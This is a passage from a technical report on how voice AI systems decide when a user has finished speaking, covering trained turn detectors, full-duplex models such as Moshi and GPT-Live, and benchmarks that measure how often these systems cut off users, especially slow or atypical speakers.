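Ekstedt and Skantze (2022) altered recordings in *How Much Does Prosody Help Turn-taking?* and found that VAP had learned to use pitch and other features of delivery without being instructed to. *What makes a good pause?* (2023) used a computer model of turn-taking and found that adding a filler to a yes/no question made the model much more likely to predict that the speaker would continue. Higher, louder and longer fillers had a stronger effect, but the choice between "uh" and "um" made no significant difference. A quiet, low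 "um" may therefore be less likely to prevent an interruption.

VAP learns from human conversations, so it predicts what the people in the recordings would have done, which is not always what an assistant should do. If listeners in the training data tended to step in after a certain kind of hesitation, the model will predict a shift there, even if the speaker had more to say.

### Complete sentences that need no answer

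A caller comparing flights might mutter "that one leaves too early" and keep reading. The sentence is complete, but the caller doesn't want a reply. A detector that judges only completeness would let the system interrupt the caller's thinking.

*HiThink Turn* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) separates whether speech is finished from whether it calls for a reply. Its model labels finished speech "response" if it calls for a reply and "complete" if it doesn't. "Is there a later one?" would be labelled "response". Other labels cover noise, incomplete speech, backchannels and interruptions. The model updates its decision every 240 ms and takes into account whether the system is speaking, because backchannels and interruptions can occur only while it is.

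When a user interrupts the system (barge-in), the system often shouldn't wait for the user to finish. Chen and colleagues had a language model mark the shortest opening of each request that made the user's intention clear. In a test with interrupting users, acting on these openings raised the share of interruptions handled successfully from 89 to 98 percent and cut the average time to a decision from 3.4 to 1.3 seconds.

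The training set contained 7,633 hours of English and Chinese audio, some of it synthetic. A language model used the transcripts to label which sentences needed an answer, and nobody asked the speakers what they meant. An indirect request such as "I can't find my booking" could therefore go unanswered.

HiThink Turn still depends partly on silence. It misclassified 12 percent of complete English utterances, often because the recording stopped right after the last word. Adding 0.3 seconds of silence corrected 61.5 percent of those errors.

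### Predicting the ending in advance

People usually begin planning a reply before the other person has finished. Udupa, Watanabe and colleagues (2026), in *Endpoint Anticipation for Low-Latency Spoken Dialogue*, give a voice system a similar head start. Every 80 ms, their model estimates whether the user's turn will end within a set time, from 320 to 2,560 ms. If an ending seems near, the system drafts the first few words of a reply, converts them to speech and stores the audio. It plays the audio only when a separate end-of-turn detector confirms that the user has finished. If the user keeps talking, the system later discards the draft.

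At one setting, the model typically predicted the ending of a turn 640 ms ahead, but in 66 percent of turns it first raised at least one false alarm. A false alarm only makes the system draft a reply too early, which wastes computing power but doesn't interrupt anybody. In a complete voice system, the method cut the average response delay from 1,195 to 690 ms. It worked better on structured tasks such as bookings than on free telephone conversation, where endings are harder to predict.

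Anticipation does not prevent cut-offs by itself, because the separate detector still decides when the turn is over. But it saves about half a second, so a developer could make the system wait longer before answering without increasing the total delay. *Next-Turn* forecasts when a speaker will resume, which is more directly relevant to cut-offs.

### What a detector learns from its training speech

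The same detector can behave very differently depending on the recordings it is trained on. In *The Importance of Speech Genre for End-of-Turn Detector Training*, Sharon, Hacioglu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a detector on 10,000 turns from call-centre conversations between people, and another on 10,000 single utterances, some of them synthetic, addressed to machines. The small model (1.8 million parameters) made a new estimate every 10 ms from the sound of the voice and the length of the silence.

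The two training sets differed mainly in the number of pauses. The call-centre turns averaged 2.1 pauses of at least 400 ms, compared with 1.2 in the utterances to machines. In the table, the cut-off rate is the share of utterances in which the detector first declared an ending more than 50 ms before the true ending. The delay is the median time from the true ending to a correct decision.

| Test speech | Cut-off rate, trained on conversation | Cut-off rate, trained on single utterances | Delay, trained on conversation | Delay, trained on single utterances |
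|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call-centre conversations | 19.1% | 71.5% | 190 ms | 20 ms |
| Other two-person conversations | 6.6% | 44.7% | 400 ms | 260 ms |
| Complete single turns | 15.4% | 40.7% | 250 ms | 50 ms |
| Short voice commands | 29.1% | 41.1% | 140 ms | 20 ms |

The copy trained on conversation cut people off less in every test, but it also waited longer, which could explain part of the improvement. To check this, Sharon and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they gave two other models segments of speech from both finished and unfinished turns. Every segment ended in 150 ms of silence, so the models couldn't use the length of the silence to tell them apart.

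Training on conversation still helped both models considerably on conversational test speech. In the two-person conversations, the versions trained on single utterances did no better than chance. They did better than the versions trained on conversation on complete single turns, probably because the test and training recordings came from the same source. The choice of training data made almost no difference on short commands, so a developer who tests a detector only on commands could miss its poor performance in conversation.

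Pauses may not explain the whole effect, because the conversations were all in English, while the single utterances came from many languages and included synthetic voices. Sharon and colleagues point out that the other two-person conversations came from an independent collection, but those were in English too, so language could still explain some of the gap.

Training on more conversational data does not reliably fix the problem either. When Sharon and colleagues trained Smart Turn further on their call-centre recordings, it missed far fewer endings in the call-centre test, but the share of utterances it cut off rose from 29 to 64 percent.

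All these detectors learn what an ending sounds like from the speakers in their training data, so they can misjudge people who sound different. Inoue, Jiang and colleagues (2024) found in *Multilingual Turn-taking Prediction Using Voice Activity Projection* that a VAP model trained on one language predicted poorly in others. The same could happen among speakers of one language. Daily designed Smart Turn's training data around two kinds of unfinished sentence, those that end in a filler and those whose intonation shows that more is coming. A speaker who stops silently mid-phrase, with a falling or flat pitch, gives neither cue.

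Smart Turn's history shows how much the choice of speakers matters. Version 3.0 scored 94.3 percent in English on Daily's original test set. On a later test set that included new human recordings, it scored 88.3 percent, according to Daily's *Improved accuracy in Smart Turn v3.1*. Daily then added human recordings in English and Spanish to the training data, which raised accuracy to 94.7 percent in English and from 86.7 to 90.1 percent in Spanish. In the other 21 languages, for which Daily had no new speakers, accuracy stayed about the same.

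## What changes when a model listens and speaks at the same time?

A full-duplex model outputs a continuous stream of speech and silence while it receives the user's audio. It doesn't wait for a detector to signal the end of the user's turn.

*Moshi* (Défossez, Mazaré and colleagues, 2024) describes the design of a full-duplex model built at the research lab Kyutai. OpenAI has since released a more capable one but has disclosed little about how it works, so Moshi is more useful for seeing how a full-duplex model handles a pause.

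### How Moshi works

Moshi divides sound into 80 ms frames, or 12.5 per second. A compression model converts each frame into eight numbers, each with 2,048 possible values. The first number mainly captures the speech content, and the other seven add acoustic detail.

Eight streams of numbers represent the user's audio, eight more represent Moshi's own, and a seventeenth stream holds the text of what Moshi is saying. For each frame, a large network that began as a 7-billion-parameter text model summarises the conversation so far. A smaller network then produces Moshi's next frame, text first, then sound.

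When Moshi isn't talking, it generates near-silence the same way it generates speech. Its text stream fills with a padding symbol, which means no new word is starting. Just before a word, a different symbol ends the padding. Forcing that symbol makes Moshi start talking immediately. Défossez and colleagues did this when they tested Moshi on spoken quiz questions, so those scores don't show whether Moshi can find the end of a question by itself.

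None of the streams marks where a turn begins or ends. Moshi was trained to predict both sides of a conversation, but in live use the system replaces the predicted user audio with the real audio. Each new frame of the user's voice can therefore change what Moshi does next, whether it is silent or in the middle of a sentence. Its latency, which measures how fast it can react rather than how long it waits after a turn, is 160 ms in theory and about 200 ms in practice.

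### A choice at every frame

Take the caller who stops after "I'd like to book a flight to". Over the next second, Moshi generates 12 or 13 frames, and a reply could start in any of them. Let p₁ be the chance that Moshi starts to speak in the first frame of the silence, p₂ the chance that it starts in the second if it hasn't already, and so on. The chance that it stays silent for n frames is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

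A silence timer fits the same formula, with p equal to 0 in every frame before the threshold and 1 at the threshold. A full-duplex model can set p to any value in between and change it from frame to frame. Ideally, p would stay near zero after "to" and jump once the caller has named the city.

During a pause, p has to stay very near zero, because small chances add up over many frames. Suppose p is 1 percent in every frame of a pause (an invented figure, like the others in this example). The model would then interrupt 12 percent of one-second pauses. A user who paused six times in a turn, roughly like speaker B in the earlier example, would be interrupted in 53 percent of turns. To reduce that to one turn in ten, the model would have to keep p at about 0.14 percent. Once the user has finished, though, p would need to rise to about 21 percent for the model to have an even chance of answering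 within three frames, or 240 ms.

So the model still has to tell a pause from the end of a turn. It makes that judgement more than twelve times a second instead of once per silence, and in this example p has to rise about 150-fold when the turn ends.

Moshi also draws each value at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so it might interrupt one pause and wait through another that is identical.

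### Timing learned from telephone calls

Défossez and colleagues first trained Moshi on 7 million hours of audio, most of it containing English speech, with all the voices mixed together. They then used software to separate one speaker from the rest, but the result had no overlapping speech and was perfectly silent whenever a speaker was inactive. For realistic timing, they used 2,000 hours of phone calls between randomly paired people who had a set topic to discuss. The last stage used more than 20,000 hours of synthetic conversation between a user and an assistant, with scripts written by a language model whose standard instructions included "Use short turns."

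Défossez and colleagues tested whether Moshi had learned the rhythm of the phone calls by giving it ten-second openings from real calls and having it continue them as both speakers. They did this at three temperatures. A lower temperature makes the random draws favour the most likely values more strongly. The table gives the results in seconds per minute of dialogue.

| | Real calls | Moshi, temperature 1.0 | Moshi, temperature 0.9 | Moshi, temperature 0.8 |
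|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 51.1 | 50.8 | 44.7 | 35.1 |
| Pauses | 6.4 | 7.0 | 9.1 | 13.2 |
| Gaps | 4.2 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 12.5 |
| Overlap | 3.3 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

At a temperature of 1.0, Moshi comes close to the real calls. At 0.8, it produces more than twice as much silence, probably because silence is often the most likely continuation. A developer could lower the temperature to make the model wait longer, but that would also change which words it chooses.

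Matching the totals is easier than pausing and replying in the right places, and these dialogues involved no real user. *Moshi*, Kyutai's slide presentation on the model, lists replying too quickly or staying silent among the remaining issues.

Unlike the waiting rule, the training also set no explicit penalties for cut-offs and delays. It rewarded Moshi for predicting what came next in the recordings, so the model learned whatever balance the people on the phone had struck between interrupting and waiting. Engineers can also shift that balance unintentionally. In the first stage, Défossez and colleagues halved the weight of the padding symbol because it was so common. On its own, this would make a model somewhat too likely to start a word, though the later stages may have corrected it.

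### GPT-Live

In July 2026, OpenAI replaced ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which relied on silence to detect the end of a turn, with a full-duplex model called GPT-Live. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the new model chooses many times per second whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It can say "mhmm" while the user talks. It passes questions that need a web search or longer reasoning to a separate model and can keep talking with the user while that model works.

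OpenAI also claims that ChatGPT Voice now waits when a user pauses to think, and that it will stay quiet and listen if asked to. The second ability is new and useful because users can ask for more time in plain words, whereas usually only the developer can change how long a silence timer waits.

However, the chat display and parts of OpenAI's analytics and safety systems still need separate user and assistant messages, as Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*. A server therefore uses partial transcripts and timing to work out who has the floor. It treats the newest message as provisional and finalises it once a speaker has held the floor for long enough. Finalising too early fragments the history, and waiting too long delays the transcript. This is still the end-of-turn problem, but the stakes are lower because a mistake garbles the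 record without interrupting anyone.

Developers who build on GPT-Live face the same task. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), which announced the developer version that September, says the model "natively supports turn detection" but doesn't explain what that consists of. OpenAI's *Managing GPT-Live sessions* lists no turn-detection setting, and the transcripts contain no event that marks a completed turn. Outside toolkits mark turns themselves. According to Pipecat's *OpenAI GPT-Live*, its software infers the user's turns from the transcript. LiveKit divides the model's own speech wherever the model pauses for more than about half a second.

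Several other companies have comparable systems. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a July 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, mentions an open Nvidia model that builds on Moshi and a Thinking Machines Lab model that, like GPT-Live, has a second model reasoning in the background. It also mentions Google's Gemini Live, which offers continuous conversation.

The label "full-duplex" is loose, though. A system can send and receive sound at the same time and still rely on a timer to decide when to answer. *DuplexAct* (Dong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models under that label, including Gemini 3.1 Flash Live and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2.1, but Google's Live API and OpenAI's Realtime API still come with the default silence timers described earlier.

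### Better evidence for each decision

A full-duplex model has far more information than a silence timer, as do the trained detectors that combine words, sound and the assistant's last question. Full-duplex operation differs in that the same model composes the reply and times it. Uberti and Malkani describe the earlier turn detectors as "tiny models", which had to decide that the turn was over before the much larger language model could begin.

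A full-duplex model could also adapt to the person it is talking to. Moshi can take in several minutes of conversation, including every pause the user has made. If a user has resumed after five long silences, a model trained to predict conversation could predict that they will resume after the sixth. Phone callers seem to settle into a shared tempo, so the training data contain the pattern, but no published results show whether Moshi or GPT-Live has learned it.

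### Recovering from a mistaken start

When a turn-based system cuts a user off, it may treat half a sentence as the whole request. A full-duplex model keeps receiving the user's audio while it speaks, so it still gets the rest of the sentence and can stop talking within a few frames if the user continues. A false start of half a second is much less disruptive than a full answer to an incomplete request.

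According to OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live*, the model may keep speaking briefly after an interruption, and instructions can encourage it to yield but can't precisely control when it stops. An application can cut off the sound that reaches the user, but LiveKit warns that the model keeps talking until it stops on its own. The model's record of the conversation then contains words the user never heard, and it may refer back to them.

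The recovery also depends on the user making a sound. If someone is trying to speak but can't get the word out, the model has nothing new to react to and may continue its mistaken reply. The user may also lose their place in the sentence, and the model can't undo that by stopping quickly.

GPT-Live determines when to pass a task to another model, and it may do so before the user has finished the request. This mistake can be silent. For example, a caller might ask for a repair appointment on Thursday, pause, and then say "Actually, Friday instead." Stopping GPT-Live's speech doesn't cancel work that has already begun in the background. OpenAI's *Migrate to GPT-Live* therefore tells developers to check, before booking anything, that the date and the confirmation still match the caller's latest request.

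### No threshold to adjust

With a silence timer, a developer can lengthen the wait to three seconds and calculate how many of a user's pauses will still outlast it. GPT-Live has no such timer to adjust, and LiveKit's turn-detection options have no effect on it. The older Realtime API let an application control turns manually, for example by having the user press a button when they finished speaking. OpenAI tells developers who move to GPT-Live to remove those controls, because the model decides when to speak.

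Developers can control when the model speaks only through written instructions. In its sample prompt for a Hindi tutor, OpenAI tells the model to give the learner plenty of time to think, allow for long pauses, unfinished sounds, false starts and self-corrections, and wait until the learner clearly asks for feedback. In another sample, for a debate partner, OpenAI tells the model to object while the user is still talking.

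A timer can't follow an instruction to be "exceptionally patient." But the phrase doesn't correspond to any number of seconds, so a developer can learn its effect only by testing it in conversations with the people who will use the product. A prompt that works with fluent testers may fail with users whose pauses are longer or fall in unusual places.

Full-duplex operation doesn't require this loss of control. Kyutai released Moshi's weights, so a developer could read the probability of the symbol that ends the padding and keep it low during a user's pauses. Dong and colleagues describe newer models with explicit signals for starting speech, stopping speech or staying silent. In principle, a developer could put an adjustable threshold on a start signal and let users choose to have the model wait longer. OpenAI could presumably offer something similar.

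The timing a model learns from its training data is harder to inspect. Moshi's sources are known, but they include calls between people chatting about a set topic, which are a poor guide to the timing of someone who needs three seconds to produce a word. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes the training data only as public material and material from partners, users, human trainers and researchers. It doesn't specify whose conversations these were or how the speakers paused.

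### What OpenAI tested

OpenAI's main evidence that GPT-Live handles turns better than Advanced Voice Mode comes from its own preference tests. Human raters compared the two in matched conversations of five to ten minutes, judging turn-taking, interruptions, flow, naturalness and overall preference. They preferred GPT-Live-1 75.7 percent of the time and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini 69.2 percent of the time. In its announcement, OpenAI doesn't identify the raters or report how they spoke.

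These results are good evidence that most people find the new system more pleasant than a silence timer. They are much weaker evidence about cut-offs, because a rater may prefer a system for several reasons. A small group could also have a bad experience without changing the overall figure much. If 5 percent of the raters spoke with long pauses and all of them preferred the old system, the overall figure would fall by at most 5 percentage points.

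Before the launch, OpenAI also ran GPT-Live silently on a share of real ChatGPT voice sessions while the older system replied to users. Uberti and Malkani describe what this revealed about delays, overload and dropped connections. Since users never heard GPT-Live's replies, the test couldn't show how they would cope with its timing.

The system card covers harmful content, such as sexual material and responses to self-harm. Specialists also tried to provoke unsafe behaviour in several languages, partly by altering the audio. The card reports no tests of turn-taking, and no tests with people who stutter, people with aphasia, older adults or second-language speakers.

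No published test appears to measure how often GPT-Live or any other full-duplex model cuts off people who stutter or have aphasia. The closest evidence is a report from the language-tutoring company Speak, passed on by OpenAI, that GPT-Live interrupted Speak's learners far less often than earlier systems had. Learners pause to search for words, so their speech is a harder test than fluent speech. But they are usually silent or say "um" during those pauses, while a person who stutters may know the word and be struggling to start it. A model could therefore handle learners' pauses well and still often interrupt people who stutter.

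## How are cut-offs measured, and how do current systems score?

Researchers count cut-offs with benchmarks, which run different systems on the same conversations and score them by the same rules. Several benchmarks appeared in 2026, and the same system sometimes scores very differently on them because each uses different speech and counts different things.

### Recall, false positives and delay

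Most tests of end-of-turn detection use recordings in which people have marked the pauses and the ends of turns. Recall is the share of true endings that the system detects. The false positive rate is the share of pauses that the system mistakes for endings, so it measures cut-offs per pause. Response delay is the time from the true end of the turn to the system's decision or, in some tests, to the start of its reply.

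A useless system can score very well on any one of these measures. A detector that treats every silence as the end of a turn has perfect recall, but it cuts the user off at every pause. A system that never speaks has no false positives. Even together, recall and false positives don't measure delay. For speaker A in the earlier example, a two-second silence timer would detect every ending and cut in at only 1 percent of pauses, but A would have to wait two seconds after every turn.

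Sharon and colleagues accepted a detection no matter how late it came, so a model could have scored well just by waiting. They therefore gave credit for a high score only when the delay stayed close to the gaps in natural conversation.

Developers can trade cut-offs against delay by changing the probability at which a trained detector lets the system speak, so a fair comparison holds either cut-offs or delay constant. The Turkish study *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?* fixed the share of pauses that a system may interrupt. When tested on speakers who were not in its training data, the best text-based detector needed an average delay of 0.87 seconds to interrupt at most 20 percent of pauses, and 1.29 seconds, or 0.42 seconds more, to interrupt at most 10 percent.

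LiveKit also uses a fixed delay in its own benchmark, which uses real user turns in 14 languages and treats every pause as a separate decision. With a delay of 300 ms, its detector had a false cut-off rate of 9.9 percent, compared with 12.9 percent for Deepgram's Flux and 27.7 percent for the ultraVAD model. With 600 ms, LiveKit's rate fell to 4.5 percent.

An average delay can also hide very slow replies. *Voice-Light* (2026), which describes a voice agent, looked for a detector with at most 5 percent false cut-offs, at least 70 percent recall, and 95 percent of decisions made within 800 ms. None of the detectors tested met all three conditions. The agent's own detector had a cut-off rate of 3.7 percent, but this was 5 errors in 134 pauses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 8 percent.

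### TurnBench

In August 2026, Jiang and colleagues published TurnBench, which tests 14 systems on 30 hours of English conversation. The 154 conversations last about 12 minutes each and cover six styles, including casual talk, argument, instruction and storytelling. Three annotators labelled every stretch of speech, and a label counted only if at least two of them agreed on it and placed its start and end within 200 ms of each other. About 14 percent of the labelled events failed this test, often because the annotators disagreed about whether an overlapping remark had taken the floor. The scores therefore exclude some of the most ambiguous moments.

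Each system lists the times at which it decided a turn was over. A decision counts as correct if it falls between 0.25 seconds before the true ending and 3 seconds after it. If no decision falls in that window, the ending counts as missed. A false positive is a decision that comes during a pause, before the speaker resumes. For detectors that output a probability, Jiang and colleagues used 38 of the conversations to find the threshold with the highest recall that kept false positives to 10 percent of pauses. They then tested the systems on the other 116.

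| System | Kind | Recall | False positive rate (per pause) | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Realtime, silence mode | Silence timer | 0.955 | 0.525 | 282 ms |
| VAP | Trained detector | 0.845 | 0.055 | 368 ms |
| ESPnet | Trained detector | 0.826 | 0.078 | 862 ms |
| WavLM-Large (anchor) | Trained detector | 0.800 | 0.054 | 1,076 ms |
| Mimi endpointer | Trained detector | 0.782 | 0.078 | 645 ms |
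| Kyutai semantic VAD | Trained detector | 0.773 | 0.059 | 1,007 ms |
| Smart Turn v3 | Trained detector | 0.752 | 0.047 | 1,017 ms |
| Loudness threshold | No training | 0.718 | 0.632 | −117 ms |
| ESPnet, separate channels | Trained detector | 0.711 | 0.081 | 730 ms |
| Gemini 3.1 Live | Speech model, tested live | 0.657 | 0.022 | 1,234 ms |
| WavLM-Large (causal) | Trained detector | 0.408 | 0.054 | 683 ms |
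| WavLM-Base (causal) | Trained detector | 0.403 | 0.061 | 701 ms |
| OpenAI Realtime, semantic mode | Trained detector | 0.303 | 0.018 | 793 ms |
| Moshi | Speech model, tested live | 0.233 | 0.044 | 702 ms |

The two OpenAI rows show the same product in two settings. In silence mode, it detected 95.5 percent of endings but cut in at 52.5 percent of pauses. Semantic mode waits longer if the words suggest that the user hasn't finished. In that mode, it cut in at 1.8 percent of pauses but detected only 30.3 percent of endings within the window. Which setting looks better therefore depends on whether a developer compares recall, the share of endings detected, or cut-offs.

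VAP, the model that predicts who will speak over the next two seconds, had the best balance of the 14. Its false positive rate was 5.5 percent per pause. If errors at different pauses are independent, a turn with six pauses has a 29 percent chance of at least one cut-off. For OpenAI's silence mode, the chance is 99 percent. These estimates also assume that the pauses are as long as the actors' were. Longer pauses would give the system more time to make a mistake.

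This matters most for the slow systems. Half of the actors' pauses lasted less than 0.51 seconds, so a system that usually takes more than a second to respond can't interrupt most of them. Gemini's low false positive rate is probably due partly to its slowness, and the rate could be considerably higher for a user whose pauses typically last one or two seconds.

The scoring rules may favour slow systems in another way, because a reply counts as a false positive only if it starts before the speaker resumes. A reply that starts a moment later doesn't count, although the user would experience it as an interruption. Jiang and colleagues streamed one side of each recorded conversation to Gemini and Moshi and used the start of the model's speech as its decision. The delays measured for these systems therefore include the time needed to produce a reply and, for Gemini, to send it over the network.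 Moshi also gradually fell silent during the long sessions, which helps explain its very low recall.

The style of conversation made little difference to recall, but it mattered more in a second test of barge-in, where the system has to tell a real interruption from a backchannel or a noise. OpenAI's silence mode mistook 46 percent of backchannels and noises for interruptions, so an "mhm" could stop the assistant mid-sentence. VAP made this mistake 11 percent of the time, but typically needed about a second to recognise a real interruption.

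In August, Jiang and colleagues concluded that no system was fast, selective and able to detect most endings. That conclusion was out of date by late November. Outside teams had submitted 15 systems to their public leaderboard, and 13 of these ranked above VAP. The top system, Kuroko, had a recall of 0.983, a false positive rate of 0.065 and a median delay of 619 ms. Neosapience's Nunchi v2 had a recall of 0.959 and a false positive rate of 0.064, with a delay of only 254 ms.

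Those 13 systems detect more endings than VAP, and some do so faster, but none had a lower false positive rate, so none cut people off less often. The leaderboard may encourage this, because it ranks systems by recall as long as they mistake no more than 15 percent of pauses for endings. Once a team is under that limit, it can't improve its rank by interrupting fewer people.

The speakers were 106 voice actors, recorded in soundproof booths with a director and a sound engineer present. Their median pause was the same as in Switchboard, a large collection of American telephone calls, so the results probably apply reasonably well to other fluent English speakers with a good microphone. But actors speak for a living, and Jiang and colleagues discarded poor-quality recordings. The only information they released about each speaker was gender and an anonymous number, so nobody can use the data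 to compare age groups or find out how well the systems work for people with a speech disorder.

### Full-Duplex-Bench

The first version of *Full-Duplex-Bench* (March 2025) tests how speech models handle pauses, backchannels, changes of speaker and interruptions by the user. For pauses, it reports how often the model takes the floor. Some pauses are synthetic, and others come from Candor, a collection of recorded video calls.

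Results on synthetic and natural pauses can differ widely. *CounselPlex* (2026), which describes a speech model for counselling, reports that the model took the floor in 6.6 percent of the synthetic pauses and 21.3 percent of the natural ones. Testing only on synthetic speech would have underestimated the rate of cut-offs by a factor of roughly three. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026), in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents*, reviewed 52 works that evaluate timing and found that only 24 reported using real human speech.

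Moshi's scores on two benchmarks differ so much that neither alone predicts what a user would experience. When Shamsaie and Modarressi reproduced the first version of Full-Duplex-Bench for *Neither Silence nor Overlap Is Failure* (2026), Moshi took the floor in more than 98 percent of the pause tests. On TurnBench, it did so at only 4.4 percent of pauses. The most likely reason is that Moshi replies almost immediately in short tests, with a median delay of about 0.26 seconds, but goes quiet in long ones.

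The third version, *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, April 2026), uses only real recordings of hesitant speech. It contains 100 spoken requests from 12 people, including native English speakers and people from Korean and Russian backgrounds. Most speakers used the microphone built into an everyday device. The requests include fillers, pauses, hesitations, false starts and self-corrections. To carry them out, the system has to use software tools, for example to search for a flight and book it.

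Lin and colleagues counted an interruption whenever the system started speaking before the user finished the request. The table also shows how often each system answered, how long it took on average to say its first word, and how often it completed the task correctly.

| System | Answered | Interrupted | Delay to first word | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime | 96% | 13.5% | 6.36 s | 60% |
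| Gemini Live 2.5 | 92% | 14.1% | 7.03 s | 49% |
| Gemini Live 3.1 | 78% | 19.2% | 3.95 s | 54% |
| Grok | 94% | 25.5% | 5.97 s | 43% |
| Three separate models in sequence | 100% | 33.0% | 8.78 s | 45% |
| Ultravox | 96% | 47.9% | 3.88 s | 41% |

The interruption rates appear to be shares of the requests that each system answered. GPT-Realtime's 13.5 percent, for example, corresponds to 13 interruptions in 96 answers. Comparing the rates without the "answered" column is therefore risky, because a system can't interrupt a request that it doesn't answer. Gemini Live 3.1 did not answer 22 of the 100 requests.

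The slowest system used separate models to transcribe the speech, compose the answer and speak it. It took almost nine seconds on average to say its first word but still interrupted a third of the requests. This is possible because most of the delay can come from processing after the system has classified the user's turn as finished. Ultravox opened 88 percent of its responses with a phrase such as "Let me check on that", often while the user was still talking.

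All six systems completed a smaller share of the requests with pauses than of those with fillers. GPT-Realtime, for example, completed 56 percent of the requests with pauses and 62 percent of those with fillers. The size of the difference is very uncertain because the published percentages imply only 18 requests in the pause group and 29 in the filler group.

In the same test, one system also acted too early without interrupting. A user asked for a flight to Rome and then changed the destination to Milan. Gemini Live 3.1 searched for flights to Rome, starting 2.27 seconds before the user had finished speaking.

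On September 10, 2026, OpenAI announced that its full-duplex model, GPT-Live-1, scored 30 percentage points higher on Full-Duplex-Bench than GPT-Realtime-2.1. The score combines pause handling with changes of speaker, interruptions by the user and backchannels, so the gain doesn't mean 30 fewer cut-offs in every 100 pauses. OpenAI also said that interruptions fell by almost 80 percent at Speak, the language-tutoring company, but it didn't give the remaining rate.

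### Simulated callers in τ-Voice

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, March 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks, such as returning a purchase or changing a flight. A language model decided what each simulated caller would say and when to interrupt, and a speech synthesiser produced the voice. The realistic version of the test added background noise, lost fragments of sound, coughs, backchannels and a range of accents.

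In that version, OpenAI's agent interrupted the caller 14 times per 100 turns, Google's 21 times and xAI's 84 times. The rate can exceed 100 because an agent can interrupt the same turn more than once. In one call, the customer had just begun explaining that there were two problems when Google's agent interrupted with "Hello!" The agent interrupted that customer five times in about three minutes.

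OpenAI's agent had the fewest interruptions and the shortest delays, but it ignored only 6 percent of the backchannels, coughs and remarks to other people that needed no reaction. The other two ignored just over half, but Google's agent scored lowest, at 69 percent, on responding when it should. All three had a serious weakness that cannot be seen from the interruption rate alone.

Ray and colleagues also tested accents separately on the shopping tasks. When callers had accents instead of clear American speech, the share of tasks completed fell from 48 to 30 percent for xAI and from 71 to 60 percent for OpenAI, but only from 45 to 44 percent for Google. These figures measure completed tasks, so they can't show whether accented callers were cut off more often. Many of the failures in the benchmark came from misheard names and email addresses.

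One of the simulated callers is a woman in her early 80s, but a synthetic voice instructed to sound elderly is weak evidence about how older people pause. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that voice agents may serve people with speech impediments badly, but none of their callers has one.

### Scoring by what the speaker wanted

The benchmarks so far treat a quick reply to a finished sentence as a success. In September 2026, Shamsaie and Modarressi published TACT, based on the idea that the right moment to reply depends on what the speaker wants. Someone who asks a question and goes quiet may want an immediate answer, or may be about to answer it themselves.

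TACT contains 9,728 short episodes, most of them from recordings of real conversations. At least three people judged what the speaker wanted at the end of each episode, and a language model's judgement also had some weight. The six options were an immediate answer, a reply after some thought, no reply to a rhetorical question, time to continue, a backchannel or other cooperative remark, and a response to an abandoned sentence.

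For each of these intents, Shamsaie and Modarressi used human conversations to estimate when people respond and how often they stay silent. The timing part of the score then compares the system with people, using the penalty

∫ w(t) (H(t) − A(t))² dt

The time t runs from 2 seconds before the end of the speaker's words to 5 seconds after it. H(t) is the share of people who would have started responding by time t. A(t) is 0 until the system starts speaking and 1 from then on. w(t) gives more weight to the moments that matter most for that intent. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the penalty to its largest possible value, so it ranges from 0 to 1. If the judges disagree about the intent, H(t) is a weighted mix of the possibilities.

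When a speaker pauses but wants to continue, people in TACT stay silent in 90 percent of cases, so H(t) never rises above 0.10. If all moments had equal weight, a system that stayed silent would score at least 0.99, while one that replied after 0.3 seconds would score less than 0.46. If the speaker wanted an immediate answer, the quick reply would score much higher than silence.

The full TACT score also covers how long the system talks and how it handles overlap. The best of the 11 systems, OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, scored 0.47, while people scored 0.86. People fall short of 1 mainly because one person's response can't match the whole range of reasonable human responses.

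The systems' main fault was replying too fast. People answered within a second in 78 percent of the episodes where the speaker wanted an immediate answer, but in only 12 percent of those where the speaker wanted a considered one. Moshi answered that fast at least 95 percent of the time in both. On the episodes that tested pauses, a dummy system that never spoke scored 0.42, better than all seven open models.

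TACT's scores also correlated more strongly with human ratings of the systems' behaviour (0.81) than older scores based on fixed time windows did (0.46). The older scoring ranked Moshi second because it was fast, while TACT ranked it tenth.

Shamsaie and Modarressi then tested whether the systems would adapt to individual speakers. They used each speaker's other conversations to build a profile, which included how often and for how long that person usually paused. Most systems received a summary of the profile as written instructions. In a second run, each system received the profile of someone with the opposite habits.

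The swap made almost no difference, changing each system's score by 0.01 or less. Shamsaie and Modarressi also measured how far the timing of responses shifted, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap at all). The largest shift for any system was 0.024, compared with 0.23 for people. So telling these systems that a user makes long pauses does not appear to make them wait longer.

This result is a good reason to doubt that a developer can protect a slow speaker from cut-offs just by mentioning long pauses in the prompt. It doesn't prove that speech models can't adapt, because they may never have learned to use a written description of someone's pauses, and the test did not include GPT-Live.

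TACT is also the only one of these benchmarks that compares turn-taking scores across groups of real speakers. The best system scored 0.07 lower for speakers of Indian English than for North Americans. The gap between age groups was 0.05, and the gap between men and women was 0.02. Human scores stayed between 0.84 and 0.87 across all groups, so no group's recordings were inherently harder to respond to.

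A gap of 0.07 is larger than the difference between the best system and the fourth-best, GPT-4o Realtime, which scored 0.43. But the 0.07 can't be converted into a number of cut-offs, because late or long-winded replies lower the score too. It also doesn't measure the effect of speaking a second language, because many speakers of Indian English have used it since childhood.

### What an average hides

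Suppose a system cuts off 3 percent of most people's utterances, but for 1 percent of users it cuts off 23.8 percent, a rate that researchers have measured among people who stutter. The average, if everyone speaks equally often, is

0.99 × 3% + 0.01 × 23.8% = 3.2%

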